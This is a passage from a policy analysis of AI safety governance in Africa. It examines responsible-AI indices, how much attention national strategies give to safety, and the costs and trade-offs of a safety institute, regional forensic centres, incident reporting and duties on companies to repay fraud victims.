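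The figure is old, since the researchers gathered evidence from November 2021 to November 2023, before the African Union published its strategy. It also leaves out 13 of the continent's UN members, and including them could put the share anywhere from 20% to 44%. The standard for "concrete" was low too, since the evidence for Kenya included a government plan that called for a future AI strategy. And a country can do a great deal against fraud that doesn't count as AI safety. Segun and colleagues cite one count that found 39 African countries already had laws on cybersecurity or cybercrime.

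A second edition of the index covers late 2023 to September 2025 but uses a different framework, so it does not update the 26.8%. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* gives 39 African countries an average of 22 points out of 100, compared with about 35 worldwide. Only 21% of the African policy measures it found were legally enforceable. Nigeria scored 45.9 and Singapore 45.2, although Singapore has led international tests of AI models. The index measures commitments to responsible AI, which can be strong in a country with little technical capacity.

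Iluobe and Selvan studied what governments say. They read 35 speeches, press releases and statements from ten African states and the African Union, issued between 2023 and 2026, and the AI strategies of 13 countries and the African Union. They rated each strategy's tone, its emphasis on development, its attention to safety and how specific it was about institutions. All the strategies scored high on development, but they differed widely on safety:

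| Attention to safety | National strategies |
|---|---|
| High | Morocco, Nigeria |
| Medium to high | Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda |
| Medium | South Africa |
| Low | Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal, Zambia |

The two researchers conclude that African governments pay comparatively little attention to AI safety. Their ratings support this for about half the countries. The sample is small, at about three statements per government, and leaves out some material because of language. The ratings also depend on the researchers' judgement, and without a comparison group they can't show whether African governments are unusual. Egypt and Benin, which rate low here, are among Africa's top five in the Global Index on Responsible AI.

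Iluobe and Selvan worry most about the gap in attention to long-term risks, such as the concentration of power in a few companies. They found more attention to near-term risks, including cybersecurity. So for fraud and ransomware, governments lack the means to deal with the danger more than they lack awareness of it.

### What governments and companies could do

Each of the main proposals has some merit, but the evidence for all of them is thin.

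| Proposal | Likely cost | Evidence that it would reduce fraud or ransomware | Who could pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| African AI safety institute | Low for a few tests, much higher for a permanent body | None so far | Governments, donors, a fund financed by AI companies |
| Regional forensic and response centres | High | Indirect: most police forces lack tools | Member states and donors |
| Shared incident reports | Low | Indirect: better data would show what works | Companies and regulators |
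| Defensive access and support | Low for access, moderate for staff | Indirect: models find many flaws | AI companies |
| Duties to stop fraud or repay victims | Moderate | Limited, but the most direct | Banks, telecom companies and platforms, partly through fees |

#### An African AI safety institute

Segun and colleagues want an institute that would test locally developed models, study risks in the region and obtain enough computing power to test frontier models. They also propose sets of test questions in more than 25 African languages. They do not estimate the cost.

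A basic fraud test would be cheap, perhaps a few tens of thousands of dollars. If researchers sent 1,000 requests in each of five languages to ten models, they would get 50,000 answers. At about 1,000 tokens each and the price of Mythos 5.2, the answers would cost about $2,000. Native speakers who spent two minutes on each answer would need about 1,700 hours, or roughly one person's working year.

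The best argument for a permanent team is that someone has to repeat the test when new models come out. But a test prevents fraud only if a developer acts on the results. A sensible first step would be to let Kenya run its own fraud tasks in the network's next joint test. Adan and colleagues recommend something similar, in which each participant has direct access to models and leads at least one part of the test.

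#### Regional forensic and response centres

Forensic tools are in short supply, and sharing makes sense for expensive equipment that a small country rarely uses. In a hypothetical example, a forensic laboratory costs $2 million a year. If one country sends it 200 phones a year, each examination costs $10,000. If ten such countries share it, the cost per examination falls to $1,000.

Staffing one emergency desk around the clock takes about five people, more than some national teams employ. If ten countries share a desk, they need about five people in total instead of 50, as long as the staff speak the necessary languages and know whom to call in each country.

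Regional centres should handle work that can wait, such as analysing malicious software, and work that a responder can do by phone. National authorities would still freeze stolen payments. Courts would also need to accept evidence that had been sent abroad for analysis.

#### Incident reports that cover African victims

African regulators have no right to see the incident reports that AI developers send to the European authorities. But developers could publish how many accounts they ban for fraud each quarter and, where known, the countries of the offenders and intended victims. Payment companies could publish fraud rates per account, which INTERPOL's assessment lacks.

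This would cost little, because the companies already keep much of the information. The annual AI safety forum that Segun and colleagues propose for the African Union could collect it, since their proposal already includes a yearly report on risks and incidents. Better data would help governments avoid spending money on measures that don't work, though it would not directly stop thefts.

#### Help from AI companies

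Many teams can't fix the flaws that the strongest models find, so an AI company that wants to help should pay for engineers as well as access to the models. Thirty engineers at an assumed $40,000 each would cost $1.2 million a year.

The help also has to last. Adan and colleagues studied 12 African projects that evaluate AI, and all of them ran on temporary resources. Free credits for computing or model access expire, and researchers who need a renewal may hesitate to criticise the company that grants it. An independent fund that commits funding for several years would reduce both problems.

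#### Duties to stop fraud or repay victims

A company that bears its customers' losses has a reason to prevent them. Suppose thieves take $1 million a year from a wallet company's customers, and a better check would cost $200,000 and prevent $400,000 of the losses. If the company has to repay 10% of losses, the check saves it only $40,000, so the company won't buy it. If the company has to repay 60%, Safaricom's share in the Kariuki case, the check saves it $240,000, which is more than the check costs.

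Customers would probably pay part of the cost through higher fees. If thieves take 0.1% of the money people send and companies repay half, repayment costs companies one cent on a $20 transfer. A repayment duty could also attract false claims, or lead companies to turn away customers they consider risky. A cap on repayments and a short deadline for reporting would limit these problems.

National regulators can impose such duties on banks and telecom companies now. Platforms that carry fraudulent advertisements are harder to regulate, because a small country has little influence over a company based in California. Segun and colleagues suggest that African Union members negotiate collectively with technology companies. Companies would find a rule that applied in 55 states much harder to ignore than one that applied only in Togo.

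### Is ordinary policing the better remedy?

A sceptic could say that hardly any of this concerns AI. Thieves exploit careless SIM swaps, old routers and slow police, and governments should fix those problems whether or not the thieves use AI. The sceptic is mostly right, and a dollar spent on replacing routers probably prevents more harm in Africa than a dollar spent on an AI summit.

Ordinary defences can also be part of AI policy. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience "the most neglected component" of defences against AI risks. They expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they want protection that works even if offenders can use such models. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) made a similar case at a time when many proposals focused on changing how developers build and release models.

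The "most neglected" claim is a premise of the research organisation that Kapoor and colleagues are founding, so they have a stake in it. It still fits the African evidence well. A payment hold works whether a person or an AI deceived the victim, and whether the model came from a careful company or a criminal forum.

They also expect people and organisations to change more slowly than AI improves. That may delay AI's effects on society as a whole, but it puts defenders at a disadvantage. A hospital needs a budget and a technician to replace a router, while a small criminal group can adopt a new tool the same afternoon. Resilience may therefore come too late in some places, which is a reason to keep restricting the most dangerous models for as long as that gives defenders more time.

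### Is AI safety a luxury?

Governments that can't supply reliable electricity or basic health care may reasonably make AI safety a lower priority. Iluobe and Selvan quote the Nigerian businessman Tony Elumelu, who said that "Africa should not even talk about AI" while people lack electricity. They reply that harms such as disinformation and the misuse of surveillance are already present, and that the trade-off between safety and opportunity is "largely artificial".

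The first part of the reply works well for fraud. A trader who loses a week's stock has a development problem, and people who don't trust mobile money will use it less. But the trade-off is real when skilled people are scarce, because a specialist who spends the year testing frontier models can't spend it at the national CERT. A poor country with only a handful of specialists should usually staff its CERT first, and the African Union or a regional institute can test models on behalf of many countries.

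### What happens when donors leave?

Much of Africa's work on AI safety depends on two foreign funders, Canada's International Development Research Centre and Britain's foreign ministry. According to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026), they pay for the Global Index on Responsible AI, which documents the gap, and for a new African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, which has begun some of the work to fill it. They also funded the paper by Segun and colleagues, which proposes an institute for that purpose. If the funders' priorities change, all of this work could shrink at once, just as a CERT can lose its foreign training.

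Local funding would be more secure. A levy of one cent on every $1,000 of African mobile money transactions would raise $14 million a year, enough to employ 280 investigators at an assumed cost of $50,000 each. Southern Africa accounts for only $8 billion of those transactions and would contribute $80,000, so the region's richer countries would have to pay in other ways. Taxes on mobile money are also unpopular. Donors could ease the change by first paying for equipment and training, then reducing their share on a fixed schedule while the government takes over the salaries.

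### Could the help serve repression?

Police can use tools meant for catching fraudsters against the government's critics, as the debate over cybercrime treaties has shown. AI adds to this danger. Segun and colleagues report that Ugandan police credited facial recognition with helping them arrest more than 836 suspects, while activists feared that the government would misuse it. The Global Center on AI Governance found credible evidence that governments had misused AI in 35 of 135 countries. It also documented uses in Ghana, Kenya and Uganda that it considers unacceptably risky. Ghana and Kenya are among the countries best placed to use foreign help well, so donors can't avoid the problem by working only with capable states.

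Global AI governance bodies can choose more carefully what kind of help to offer. Repayment duties, software updates and short holds on suspicious payments protect victims without letting anyone read private messages. The early-warning system that Segun and colleagues propose is riskier because it would look for fake content and manipulation on messaging services as well as on radio and social media. Limiting it to public posts and messages that users choose to report would remove much of the risk.

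Forensic laboratories are the hardest case, because the equipment that unlocks a fraudster's phone will also unlock a journalist's. A regional laboratory could refuse any phone without a judge's order, and publish how many phones it examined for each country and for which offences. A government could still buy its own equipment to spy on its critics, but donors would not have paid for it.
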